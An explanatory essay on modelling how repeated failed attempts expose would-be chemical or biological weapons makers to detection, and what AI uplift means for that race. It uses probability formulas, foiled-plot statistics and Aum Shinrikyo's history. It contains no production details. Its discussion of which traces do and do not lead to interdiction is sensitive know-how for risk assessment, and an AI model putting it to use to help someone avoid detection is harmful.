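# Detection and interdiction risk across repeated weapons-development attempts

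## Why failed attempts matter to estimates of AI-assisted weapons risk

Chemical and biological weapons are difficult to make, and people who try usually fail several times before anything works, if it ever does. Each failure uses up time, money and materials, and gives suppliers, neighbours, colleagues or police a chance to notice. An estimate of the risk therefore has to cover both whether the work would succeed and whether the authorities would stop it first. Published risk models represent technical success in some detail and discovery more coarsely, often as a single probability for the whole effort.

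Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their strongest models as possibly able to help people with modest technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) recounts that they did so largely as a precaution. The companies evaluate models using expert-level questions, exercises in which specialists grade plans, and laboratory trials such as the one the research group Active Site ran with novices. Estimating risk from evaluation scores also requires modeling what a person would do with the AI's help, including how often they would fail.

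### Attempts, exposure and interdiction

A harmless example helps explain the terms. A potter wants to reproduce an old glaze that comes out right in one firing in ten. She rents a workshop from an owner who forbids kilns.

An *attempt* is one try at a production step or at the whole weapon, ending in success or failure. For the potter, an attempt is one firing, and its probability of success (*p*) is 0.1. *Exposure* means the opportunities for discovery that an effort has created so far. Each firing adds some, such as a smell of smoke, a higher electricity bill, or a bag of ruined pots by the door, though most don't lead to discovery.

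*Detection* is the moment when authorities recognise that an effort may be a weapons project. In the example, this is when the owner works out that his tenant has a kiln. *Interdiction* is action by authorities that stops the effort, such as an arrest or a seizure. In the example, the owner takes the kiln away. Police may watch a suspect for months between detection and interdiction. For simplicity, the detection risk per attempt (*d*) combines the two into the probability that a failed attempt leads to detection and interdiction before the next one.

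The *attempt budget* (*n*) is the largest number of attempts that an actor can or will make. Money, materials or patience may set this limit. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) mentions the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, which failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax, gave up, and made the nerve agent sarin instead. An attempt budget can run out because the people involved lose heart or see an easier route, even if the police never intervene.

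*Uplift* is the increase in an actor's chance of success from using AI, compared with what was available without it. If advice from an AI system took the potter from one good firing in ten to two in ten, the uplift would be the additional one in ten. Its size depends on the baseline. OpenAI's safety framework, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so whatever a novice could already get from textbooks and a search engine does not count as uplift.

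### The usual risk formula

Most quantitative work on misuse starts from a multiplication. Anterola and colleagues write it, for each type of attack, as

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of independent attack attempts or opportunities in a year, *P* the probability that one of them succeeds, and *h* the harm that a success would cause. *P* is itself a product. The analyst divides the path to an attack into stages and gives each a probability of success, on the condition that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose that 20 people a year try something with three necessary stages, that the stages have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that a success would injure 100 people. All these figures are invented. *P* is then 0.02 and the expected harm is 20 × 0.02 × 100, or 40 injuries a year.

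The formula is popular for two reasons. It shows which stage limits the total most. In the example, perfecting the first stage would only double the total, while perfecting the last would increase it tenfold. The formula also clearly defines what AI adds, as the difference between the results calculated with and without AI. Righetti's model of bioterrorism, written for the research organisation GovAI, multiplies six factors in the same way.

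Anterola and colleagues decline to estimate *N* or *h* for biological attacks, because sophisticated modern attacks are so rare that there is no record to calibrate against. Cyberattacks are common enough to count. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits *N* for these attacks into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 actors each launch 200 attacks a year, 5 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is then $100 million a year.

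The split lets Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher probability that an attack succeeds, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI, their answers varied much more for quantities such as attempts per actor than for probabilities. Some of this difference is expected because probabilities, unlike counts, cannot exceed one, but it still suggests that the number of attempts is among the harder things to estimate, even in a field with plenty of data.

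Even when attempts are counted separately, the multiplication gives the two-hundredth attack the same weight as the first. This is a fair approximation when a failed attack has few consequences for the attacker, but a poor one for somebody building a weapon in secret, who reaches the tenth attempt only if none of the previous nine has led to an arrest.

Multiplying the number of attempts by the probability of success gives the average number of successes, not the chance of at least one. If each firing has a one in ten chance of producing a good pot, ten firings produce one good pot on average, but about 35 percent of potters who fired ten times would have none. For a weapon, the chance of at least one success is usually the relevant figure, because the actor may want only one.

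### What a single success probability conceals

That chance is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent and each has the same probability *p* of working. Each of the potter's attempts fails with probability 0.9, so all ten fail with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.35. The chance that at least one works is therefore about 65 percent. For *n* attempts, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

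An analyst might reasonably assign the same 65 percent probability for this stage to quite different people. The table below compares four of them, each of whom stops at the first success and works without interference.

| Success probability per attempt (*p*) | Attempt budget (*n*) | Chance that some attempt works | Average number of failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 1 | 65% | 0.3 |
| 19% | 5 | 65% | 2.8 |
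| 10% | 10 | 65% | 5.9 |
| 5.1% | 20 | 65% | 12.0 |

The actor in the bottom row fails more than thirty times as often as the one in the top row, though the stage probability is identical. These extra failures may decide the outcome if somebody is looking; otherwise, they only add expense and tedium. Each failed attempt uses up materials that the actor must buy again, and adds days or weeks during which someone may visit or an accomplice may talk.

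(Real attempts are less tidy than this. People learn from mistakes, so *p* may rise as they go, and someone with a fundamentally flawed method may have a *p* of zero however long he persists.)

Published estimates also hide how long people keep trying. In a forecasting survey that Righetti draws on, the median respondent gave someone with a bachelor's degree in a technical subject a 0.8 percent chance of producing a known virus in the laboratory after three months of work, 3.5 percent after six months and 7 percent after twelve. Most people would give up early, so the overall rate is about 1 percent, and some 63 percent of that total comes from people who keep going for a year or more. Most of the estimated technical success is therefore among the people who would have to avoid detection longest. The laboratory rate assumes that law enforcement does not interfere, so a separate factor later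 in the model has to account for all of the interdiction risk.

Anterola and colleagues similarly assign a single probability to evading screening, surveillance and attribution, the last stage in their six-stage chain for biological attacks. An analyst could lower that probability for an actor who has failed a dozen times, but nothing prompts the adjustment because the formula does not include the number of failures.

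### Who has to be lucky only once

A well-known remark about terrorism seems to suggest, by contrast, that repetition is the attacker's great advantage. In October 1984 the Provisional IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying with members of her cabinet. She survived, and the group told her in a statement that "we only have to be lucky once", while she would have to be lucky always. *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton* (Mac Eoin, 2001) reproduces the statement, and the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* has the same wording.

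This is the potter's calculation again. If each attempt has the same chance of success, enough attempts make at least one success almost certain. But the calculation assumes that the attacker remains free to try again, which is far from guaranteed. Police traced the man who hid the Brighton bomb and arrested him in June 1985, when he was part of a team preparing another series of bombings, and the courts sent him to prison. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get lucky' only once* applies the remark to a later splinter group that kept mounting attacks in the hope that one would succeed. The heavy infiltration mentioned in the headline is a counterargument, because each new plan also gives informers another opportunity.

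The asymmetry largely reverses for a person developing a weapon in secret. The developer needs the procedure to work only once but must go unnoticed after every earlier failure, while the authorities need to detect only one of them. Suppose each failed firing carried a 5 percent risk that the owner would find the kiln and remove it. A potter who would need nine failures before succeeding would have a 63 percent chance (0.95^9) of getting through all nine. A risk that looks negligible for a single firing would therefore stop more than a third of such potters before their first good pot.

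### Two effects of fewer failures

AI that reduces the number of failed attempts therefore helps the actor in two ways. It raises the chance that an attempt works before the actor runs out of money or patience, and it shortens the period during which the actor is at risk of detection. Two more quantities separate these effects. The *technical factor* (*T*) is the probability that the actor would succeed within the attempt budget if nobody were trying to detect the work. The *survival factor* (*S*) is the probability that the actor is still undetected when success comes, given that it would come within the budget. The probability of succeeding before being caught is *T* × *S*.

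With no limit on firings, the potter would fail nine times on average before her first success. Suppose an AI system halves this to four and a half. Her success probability per attempt then rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent (slightly less than double, because the successful firing still takes one attempt). With a budget of ten firings, *T* rises from 65 percent to 87 percent, an increase of about a third. *S* also rises, by an amount that depends on how dangerous each failure is.

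Which of the two factors grows by the larger proportion depends on *p*, *n* and *d* together. An actor who can make only one attempt has no earlier failures that could have led to detection, so the entire benefit of AI is technical. An actor with unlimited attempts and a method that sometimes works would eventually succeed with or without AI if nobody intervened. *T* is then 100 percent in both cases, and the entire benefit comes from lower exposure. Real actors fall between these two extremes.

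This comparison varies only the number of failures. It holds the attempt budget and the detection risk per attempt fixed, but AI could well change both. Someone who gets encouraging advice after each failure may persist longer than he otherwise would, and another person could notice the questions he types into a commercial AI service.

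## How failed attempts come to the notice of authorities

A failed attempt can draw attention through a strange smell, an order for more supplies, or a helper who has second thoughts. AI that prevents failures would remove some of these traces but not all, because much of an effort's risk of detection has little to do with failure. The risk also grows with the number of attempts, how long the effort lasts, and how many people know about it.

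### What makes exposure grow

The number of replacement purchases rises roughly with the number of attempts. Each new order can make a seller suspicious, and it leaves a record that police can find later. In June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo carried out a fatal sarin attack in the Japanese city of Matsumoto. According to Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth’s deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, police traced purchases of raw materials to one of the cult's front companies within a month.

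Attempts can also cause accidents and injuries, presumably more often when the people involved are unskilled. These bring in outsiders such as firefighters, doctors and neighbours, who have no reason to keep the attempt secret. An accident can spoil an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded as easily as one that would have failed, so this risk depends on the total number of attempts.

A visible test may attract far more attention if it succeeds than if it fails. When Aum tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, it caused a bad smell and some complaints. The Matsumoto attack worked, and it started the investigation that led to the cult. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 1995) describes a confession that members treated the attack partly as a trial run. A model that counts only failed attempts leaves out the risk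 that a successful test will expose the group.

The longer an effort lasts, the more likely someone is to discover it, even if nothing goes wrong. A landlord might visit, an inspector might check the wiring, or police might come about something else. Fewer failures usually shorten the effort, but they may not shorten it much. If AI halved the time spent on attempts, someone who spends six months on preparation and one month on attempts would still be exposed for six and a half months.

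Anyone who knows about an effort can also expose it by talking. An actor may confide in others, or try to recruit them, before the first attempt. Fewer failures therefore reduce this risk only if failure led the actor to look for help.

Digital records mix all of these. Searches about what went wrong grow with the number of failures, while messages between accomplices grow with the number of accomplices and the length of the effort. Records also last. A smell disperses in an afternoon, but investigators can read a message years afterwards, when something else has given them a reason to look. (Records held by AI companies are a newer example.)

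The potter from the earlier example shows how much the mix of detection sources matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the owner gets one chance to discover the kiln from each failed firing, one from each week she spends in the workshop, and four over the whole effort from each friend who knows about it. A potter with two such friends, who fires once a week and succeeds on the tenth firing, creates 9 + 10 + 8 = 27 chances. If AI halves her failures to four and a half on average, she creates 4.5 + 5.5 + 8 = 18. Her exposure falls by a third, although her failures fall by half. If six friends knew, her exposure would fall by only about a fifth.

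Opportunities for detection also differ in how likely they are to end the effort. A friend who has seen the kiln could end it with one remark, whereas the owner would probably think nothing of a whiff of smoke. The detection risk per attempt (*d*) can include the traces a failure leaves and the days it takes, but it cannot sensibly include what a friend has known since the first week. An analyst who puts all exposure into *d* will overstate how much having fewer failures lowers the risk of detection.

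### How foiled plots first came to light

Past cases offer some evidence of which of these routes matters most in practice. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011; first published 2010) examined 86 terrorist plots against US targets from 1999 to 2009. It included only plots whose planners intended casualties or catastrophic damage to infrastructure. Eighteen reached execution, counting attacks in which the bomb failed to go off. Authorities stopped the other 68, and the study recorded the first clue to each of these.

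| First clue | Foiled plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 | 43% |
| Link to known terrorists or to earlier terrorist acts | 17 | 25% |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 | 18% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 | 15% |

Of the 29 reports of a specific plot, 12 were tips from the public and 12 were cases in which a plotter tried to recruit someone who turned out to be an informant or undercover agent. These 24 cases make up more than a third of the foiled plots, and all of them depended on someone else learning of the plan. Police discovered another six plots by chance while handling routine matters such as traffic stops or parole violations.

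Failed attempts are hard to find in these data. Strom and colleagues sorted first clues into 14 types, and none of them is a botched attempt or an accident, although a few could be among the "ordinary" crimes. No first clue came from a report of stockpiled weapons or materials either, but stockpiles were among the most frequent second clues because police found them when searching a suspect's home for some other reason. The researchers call it an open question why no report of a stockpile had led directly to a plot, given that most attacks require stockpiling. This suggests that replacement purchases after a failure are more likely to confirm a suspicion than to start one.

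In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) argues that most unsuccessful attacks on the United States failed because the authorities obtained precise information about a specific plot and the group behind it, usually through domestic police and security work. Far fewer were stopped by analysts piecing together subtle clues, and the debris of a failed experiment is usually a clue of this kind.

The sample does not show that failed attempts hardly matter, though, because only seven of the 86 plots involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rest were mostly bombings, shootings and assassinations, which seldom need a long series of attempts, so the sample contains few of the failures in question. Strom and colleagues also acknowledge that it probably undercounts plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret and plots that ended on their own. It would not include someone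 who failed unnoticed for a year and then gave up.

For the same reasons, the share of plots that authorities stopped, about 80 percent, cannot be used as a value for *d*. That figure is for whole plots, most of which did not involve a series of technical failures, and it excludes plots that nobody ever noticed.

The sample offers some support for the idea that plots involving more people are more likely to be discovered. Nearly 30 percent of the 35 plots by single individuals were carried out, compared with 16 percent of those by groups. But lone attackers may have chosen simpler and more impulsive attacks, which leave less time for discovery, and the sample is too small to separate the two explanations.

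### Four steps from a trace to interdiction

A trace leads to interdiction only if someone notices it, someone reports it, the report reaches a person who can connect it with other reports, and the authorities act before the effort succeeds. If each step worked 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), only 24 percent of traces would lead to interdiction (0.7<sup>4</sup>). This is why *d* may be low even when a failure is conspicuous.

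Signs of a failed attempt often go unrecognised because they look like something ordinary. Most bad smells, for example, come from sources such as drains. Even a person who sees laboratory equipment may not know whether it is suspicious, and a neighbour who has complained twice without result may stop paying attention.

Whether a failed attempt is reported depends on who notices it. A stranger may feel silly calling the police, while an insider may be loyal, afraid or guilty. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* points out that about a dozen members of the cult's inner circle had personally committed crimes, which made it hard for them even to think of leaving. These members also knew the most about the weapons.

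The third step is difficult partly because there are many reports and many places to send them. The United States has more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies. People who handle reports of suspicious activity told Strom and colleagues that there was no common format and that anything suspicious tended to be passed to higher levels. In 2009 a Nigerian man told US officials that his son held extremist views and had recently disappeared. Officials opened a file but did not add the son's name to the main terrorist screening database because they lacked specific information. The son later boarded a flight to Detroit with a bomb, which failed to detonate.

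Authorities can also have the right information and not act on it. Almost a year before the 1999 shootings at Columbine High School in Colorado, police drew up an affidavit for a warrant to search the home of one of the attackers, who had bragged online about building bombs. They found a small bomb near his home that matched one he had described, but they never carried out the search.

Strom and colleagues found references to earlier clues of this sort in seven of the 18 executed plots. In four, authorities had disregarded the clue or failed to pass it on. In the other three, the attackers had already come to official attention through an investigation, parole supervision or airport questioning. Among the 68 foiled plots, the first clue alone justified a full investigation in 31, while 34 needed further evidence, for example from a search or surveillance. Only three depended on a link to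 another investigation or to existing intelligence, though the researchers warn that public sources probably undercount these cases.

### Aum Shinrikyo's visible failures

Few groups have failed as often or as publicly as Aum Shinrikyo. Bleek calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive yet discovered outside a state, but it seems to have harmed nobody. Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with senior members in Japan, including some on death row.

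In early 1990, after a humiliating defeat in parliamentary elections, members of Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament, an airport, two US naval bases and other sites. No one fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. Although this was a large and reckless failure by most standards, it did not get past the first of the four steps.

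That autumn the police interrupted the programme by accident. They arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud in buying land, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities there. Bleek reports that, according to a key member, the cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was imminent and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It revived the biological work in 1992. The arrests had halted a weapons programme for more than a year without the authorities detecting it. A model in which interdiction follows detection does not allow for this outcome.

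The next failures were harder to overlook. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recounts that in June 1993 about 100 people in Tokyo complained of noxious fumes from a building they associated with the cult. Members later told officials that they had been releasing anthrax there. The strain was probably harmless. Police visited and took samples, but these stayed in storage for nearly two years, and nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995.

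In September 1993 two members of the Aum cult pleaded guilty in Perth, Australia, to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. The cult also tested sarin on sheep at a remote Australian ranch that year, but investigators learned of this only later. In April 1994 a group of lawyers opposed to the cult told the police in Kanagawa, near Tokyo, about statements on sarin by its leader, Shoko Asahara. Hirata (2001), one of the lawyers, urges the authorities to stop treating an organisation's religious status as a reason not to act against it. The authorities' reluctance to confront religious organisations may help explain why Aum's visible failures had so little effect, and it limits how far the case applies to actors without such protection.

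The Matsumoto attack on 27 June 1994 killed seven people, and an eighth died later. The police first concentrated on a local resident who kept chemicals at home. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, an article about the recollections of a former senior police official, describes how this fixation hindered the pursuit of other explanations.

On 9 July, less than two weeks after a nerve gas attack a hundred miles or less away, a strong odour spread from the cult's compound in Yamanashi prefecture, near Mount Fuji, and reportedly killed plants nearby. Somebody called the police, but the cult refused to let them in and they did not pursue the matter. Their inaction looks extraordinary in hindsight, but at the time different police forces were responsible for the two events, and one of them already had a suspect.

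The visit may still have mattered, although no officer entered the compound. The Senate investigators mention a suggestion that Aum destroyed the vehicle from the Matsumoto attack because it feared police would find it. If so, the cult lost the only delivery system it had tested, which may have influenced how it carried out the later attack in Tokyo.

Police in Nagano, the prefecture that includes Matsumoto, had already traced the purchases when a detective collected soil from around the cult's facilities in early October. By mid-November, police chemists had found residue from sarin in the soil. Schreiber recounts that the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, a national newspaper, reported the finding on its front page on 1 January 1995, and that police forces from several prefectures agreed in secret meetings to search the cult's facilities simultaneously. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing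 Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025) gives 22 March as the earliest planned date for the searches, nearly nine months after the Matsumoto attack and about four months after the laboratory result.

### When the actor expects a raid

On 20 March 1995, two days before police raided Aum Shinrikyo's facilities, members of the group released sarin on three Tokyo subway lines. The attack injured thousands and killed 12 people by that year's count, which later rose to 14.

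Several accounts agree that an expected police raid prompted the Tokyo subway attack. *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, describes a growing "sense of crisis" among the leaders as the press reported on the investigations, and says Asahara ordered the attack to prevent a raid. Senate investigators learned of police evidence that the leaders planned the attack after finding out that officers were about to search for a kidnapped notary. The leaders reasoned that an attack would disrupt the investigation and give them time to flee or destroy evidence.

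The raid probably explains the timing of the attack better than Aum's intention to attack. Aum had killed with sarin before, and its leader had talked for years about bringing on the apocalypse, so it might well have attacked later in the year without any threat from the police. Whether earlier police action would have prevented the attack is disputed. One police officer said that nobody could have foreseen it. The Asahi Shimbun reported that Takashi Kakimi, who headed the National Police Agency's criminal affairs bureau at the time, has said he feels responsible for the "indecision" over a crackdown.

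In 1990, the cult had reacted to fear of a raid in the opposite way, by dismantling its facilities. This was probably because it had no working weapon to use then, whereas by 1995 it had made sarin and killed with it. Suspicion may persuade an actor to stop early in an effort but to use his weapon once he has one, which makes the interval between detection and interdiction more dangerous later in the effort. Two cases from one unusual cult cannot establish a rule, and the evidence rests partly on what members later said about their own motives. But a model that assumes detection ends the danger could not account for the Tokyo attack.

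The survival factor (*S*) has a narrower meaning, and Aum is easier to classify under it. The cult was still undetected when its sarin first killed people, at Matsumoto, so by that measure it succeeded before being caught. Each of its earlier biological failures had left it free to try again, so an estimate of *d* based on those failures alone would be close to zero.

That figure would understate how much the police affected Aum. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary on the website of the Center for a New American Security, which published Danzig's research, describes law enforcement's pursuit of the cult as "remarkably lax". It adds that occasional police action severely disrupted the weapons work and led the cult to shelve its programmes several times. "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor", Danzig said when he presented the findings. Exposure can therefore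 slow an effort, or use up some of the attempts a group is able to make, without leading to an arrest.

Failed attempts that authorities ignore can embolden the actor. Japanese specialists told Senate investigators that years of official inaction had given the Aum cult a "delusion of invincibility". Bleek similarly believes that the absence of consequences emboldened the cult, and he compares this to the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that a firm response to small offences discourages larger ones. On this view, each ignored failure makes another attempt more likely because the actor learns how little he has to fear. The Aum case fits that account, though it cannot show how the cult would have behaved under firmer policing.

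### Laboratories and arrests since 2022

More recent discoveries have also tended to begin with something other than a technical failure. In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming through the wall of a supposedly vacant warehouse, in violation of the building code. Inside was an unlicensed laboratory, where officials who searched the site in 2023 found laboratory mice and containers labelled with the names of dangerous pathogens. Federal prosecutors charged the man who ran the business with offences involving medical test kits and with making false statements, but nobody has shown that the laboratory was a weapons project.

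Reedley is therefore weak evidence about how authorities find weapons developers, but good evidence about how they find laboratories. The officer was enforcing building rules and was as likely to see the hose if the work inside was going well as if it was going badly. That chance grew the longer the business occupied the warehouse. In early 2026, police and the FBI searched a Las Vegas house linked to the same man, reportedly after a tip.

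A tip also featured in a ricin case in India. In November 2025, anti-terrorism police in the state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they accused of preparing to make the poison. They said they had received information about his extremist activities and were tracking him, and that he was carrying firearms when arrested. The alleged work was at an early stage, before a long series of failures could have exposed him. If the police account is right, AI that made his attempts more reliable would not have prevented this arrest.

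## The chance of succeeding before being caught

None of these cases gives a value for the detection risk per attempt (*d*), but a simple model shows how much the value would matter. In the model, an effort ends at its first success or at the first failure that leads to interdiction, whichever comes first, and both *d* and the success probability per attempt (*p*) stay constant.

### A race with no limit on attempts

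Suppose the potter still gets a good pot from one firing in ten, and after each failed firing there is a 10 percent chance that the owner takes the kiln away before the next. Her first firing works with probability 0.1. It fails and the owner takes the kiln away with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. It fails and she keeps the kiln with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Her chance of reaching a second firing is therefore 0.81, and the chance that this firing produces her first good pot is 0.81 × 0.1, or 0.081. For the third firing, that chance is 0.81<sup>2</sup> × 0.1, or about 0.066. Each firing adds 81 percent as much as the one before, so her total chance of ever producing a good pot is about 0.53.

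There is a shortcut. After a failure that leaves her the kiln, the potter is back where she started, with the same chance of eventual success. Call that chance *P*, and write *q* for (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), the probability that an attempt fails without ending the effort. Then *P* = *p* + *qP*, which rearranges to

*P* = *p* / (1 − *q*) = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

Failures without consequences don't affect the chance of succeeding before losing the kiln. That chance depends only on the 0.10 chance of success and the 0.09 chance of losing the kiln per attempt, and 0.10 / 0.19 is again 0.53.

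The result is simpler in odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds of succeeding before interdiction are

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / *d*

For the potter this is (1/9) / 0.1, or about 1.1. Doubling the odds of success per attempt therefore has the same effect as halving *d*. This is because *p* / (1 − *p*) is one divided by the average number of failures before a success, so the chance of succeeding before being caught depends only on that average multiplied by *d*. If AI cut the potter's average from nine failures to four and a half, her chance would rise from 53 to 69 percent. It would rise by the same amount if she failed as often as before but each failure were half as likely to make her lose the kiln. Doubling *p* itself, from 0.1 to 0.2, would raise her chance slightly more, to 71 percent, because it more than doubles the odds (from 1/9 to 1/4).

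The risk of being caught also distorts what successful efforts look like. If the owner never checked, potters would need ten firings on average to get a good pot. When the owner does check, the potters who succeed need only 5.3 on average (1 / 0.19), because many of the slower ones lose their kilns first. An analyst who knew only about the successes might conclude that nearly one firing in five works, almost twice the true rate.

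These results depend on *p* and *d* staying constant, but people learn, and *d* differs between actors and probably rises as traces build up. Interdiction is also final in the formula, whereas the 1990 arrests only interrupted Aum Shinrikyo's work.

### A limited number of attempts

With an attempt budget of *n*, the series stops after *n* terms, and the formula becomes

*P* = *p*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *q*)

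A potter limited to ten firings has a 46 percent chance of making a good pot, a 42 percent chance of losing the kiln first, and a 12 percent chance of using all ten firings without either happening. The table shows how the chance of success changes with the maximum number of firings.

| Attempt budget (*n*) | *p* = 10%, nobody looking | *p* = 10%, *d* = 5% | *p* = 10%, *d* = 10% | *p* = 20%, *d* = 10% |
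|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% | 34% | 58% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% | 46% | 69% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| No limit | 100% | 69% | 53% | 71% |

Halving *d* raises the chance of success almost as much as doubling *p* when the number of attempts is unlimited, but far less when it is small. With five attempts, doubling *p* raises the chance from 34 to 58 percent, while halving *d* raises it only to 37 percent.

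The value of extra attempts also falls faster when failures can be detected. Going from ten to twenty firings adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success if the owner never checks, but only about 6 if each failure carries a 10 percent risk of being caught. The usual risk formula treats twenty attempts as worth twice as much as ten in either case. If AI raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, as Anterola and colleagues assume for several types of cyberattacker, the formula multiplies the two gains.

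### Racing against the clock

Counting attempts is awkward when much of the exposure comes from the passage of time. The alternative is to use rates. If successes and detections each arrive at a steady rate, and detection ends the effort at once, the chance that success comes first is

success rate / (success rate + detection rate)

If a potter needs ten months on average to succeed, and the landlord needs ten months on average to find the kiln, the potter has an even chance of succeeding before being caught.

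*Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) models undercover agents trying to detect terrorist plots before they are completed. In its worked example, terrorists begin 100 plots a year, and each plot takes a year on average to complete. There are 30 agents, and each free agent detects any given plot at a rate of 0.1 a year. About half the agents are busy with plots they have already infiltrated, which leaves about 15 free and gives each plot a detection rate of 1.5 a year. The chance that a plot is completed before it is detected is therefore 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 40 percent, and the agents stop the other 60 percent.

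In Kaplan's example, every plot that the agents miss succeeds, so there are no technical failures. Unlike in the potter's race, the detection rate depends on how busy the agents are. If plots took six months instead of a year, the simple formula would put their chance of success at 57 percent. But the agents would then detect fewer plots and have more time to search for the rest. Kaplan's equations give about 18 free agents in this case and a success rate of about 52 percent, so the plotters lose at least a quarter of the advantage of speed.

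Weapons projects are probably too rare to keep many investigators busy, but false leads can. Kaplan extends the model to cover agents who spend time on plots that turn out not to exist and therefore find real ones more slowly.

Time-based exposure also raises the question of whether the successful attempt is itself risky. In the potter's race it is not. That suits a clue such as a bag of ruined pots, but a good firing produces as much smoke as a bad one. If every attempt has a probability *d* of ending the effort, whether or not it works technically, an attempt counts as a success only with probability *p*(1 − *d*), and

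*P* = *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*))

The potter's chance with unlimited firings falls from 53 to 47 percent. Doubling *p* now raises it to 64 percent and halving *d* raises it to 66 percent, whereas doubling *p* helped more earlier. Small differences between the two improvements therefore depend on a modelling choice, and an analyst should not give them much weight.

### What sets the attempt budget

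Money is the easiest limit to calculate. If the potter has $3,000, spends $1,000 on rent and a kiln, and pays $200 for each firing, she can afford ten firings. For a real weapons effort, the initial cost may matter more than the cost of each attempt. Righetti cites expert estimates of $10,000 to $100,000 for the equipment needed to make a virus, and uses the range to estimate how many people could afford to begin. The range is little help in estimating how many times they could afford to fail, which depends on what each new attempt costs once they have the equipment.

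Patience is harder to measure. Righetti estimates what share of people who intend to make a biological weapon, and have already put in one month of effort, would be willing to continue.

| Total effort | Share still willing | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32% | 20–60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7–40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2–30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1–20% |

In these figures, about half of the people drop out each time the total effort doubles. Righetti gives a range of 35 to 70 percent for the share who remain after each doubling. Small differences in that share compound, so the range at two years is very wide.

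Righetti combined several kinds of evidence. A colleague, Rose Hadshar, estimated from public accounts how long planning took in 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and in 14 attacks or plots by lone individuals, mostly with explosives. Righetti also used research on how lone attackers prepare, which mainly concerns shootings and bombings. He took direct estimates from the survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, which recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships, which he acknowledges are poor stand-ins for terrorism.

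The sources agree more on the general pattern than on the numbers. Righetti gives the survey's estimate for three months as about 35 percent in his main text and 50 percent in his appendix. At least 23 percent of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots lasted a year, about three times his best estimate, compared with 7 percent of the lone-actor plots. The historical cases are also biased in both directions. People who gave up after a few weeks probably never entered the records, which makes plotters look more patient than they are, but many of the recorded plots ended in arrest, so nobody knows how long those people would have continued.

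Combining these figures with the race formula can count arrests twice. If an arrest ended a plot after four months, counting the plot as four months of patience already reflects the arrest, and applying a separate detection risk would include it again. Righetti notes that arrests probably make the case studies understate perseverance, and his best estimate is below most of the case studies at longer durations.

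Even so, the estimates suggest that impatience could limit success more than detection does. Suppose that people make one attempt a month, that *p* and *d* are both 10 percent, and that half of those still trying give up each time the elapsed time doubles. About 21 percent would succeed before interdiction, compared with 53 percent if nobody gave up. With the same dropout rate but no detection, 26 percent would succeed, only five percentage points more, because most people give up before they have failed very often. At the patient end of Righetti's range, where 70 percent remain after each doubling, about 30 percent would succeed with detection and 45 percent without it.

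Righetti uses an invented example to show why speed matters when people are impatient. Of ten people, eight are willing to work for one month and two for three months. One month allows one attempt, with a 10 percent chance of success, and three months allow three attempts, with a 50 percent chance overall. The expected number of successes is 8 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.5, or 1.8. If AI let everyone fit three attempts into the first month, the expected number would be 10 × 0.5, or 5.

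The 50 percent figure implies that people improve between attempts, because three independent attempts with a 10 percent chance each would produce at least one success only 27 percent of the time. Without that improvement, the expected number of successes would rise from about 1.3 to 2.7. The example also leaves out detection. Making more attempts in the same month would give others less time to notice each one, but would also produce more failures for them to notice.

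An actor may also stop because the accumulated risk seems too high. If he will tolerate at most some probability of interdiction, his budget is the largest whole number *n* for which

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ tolerated risk

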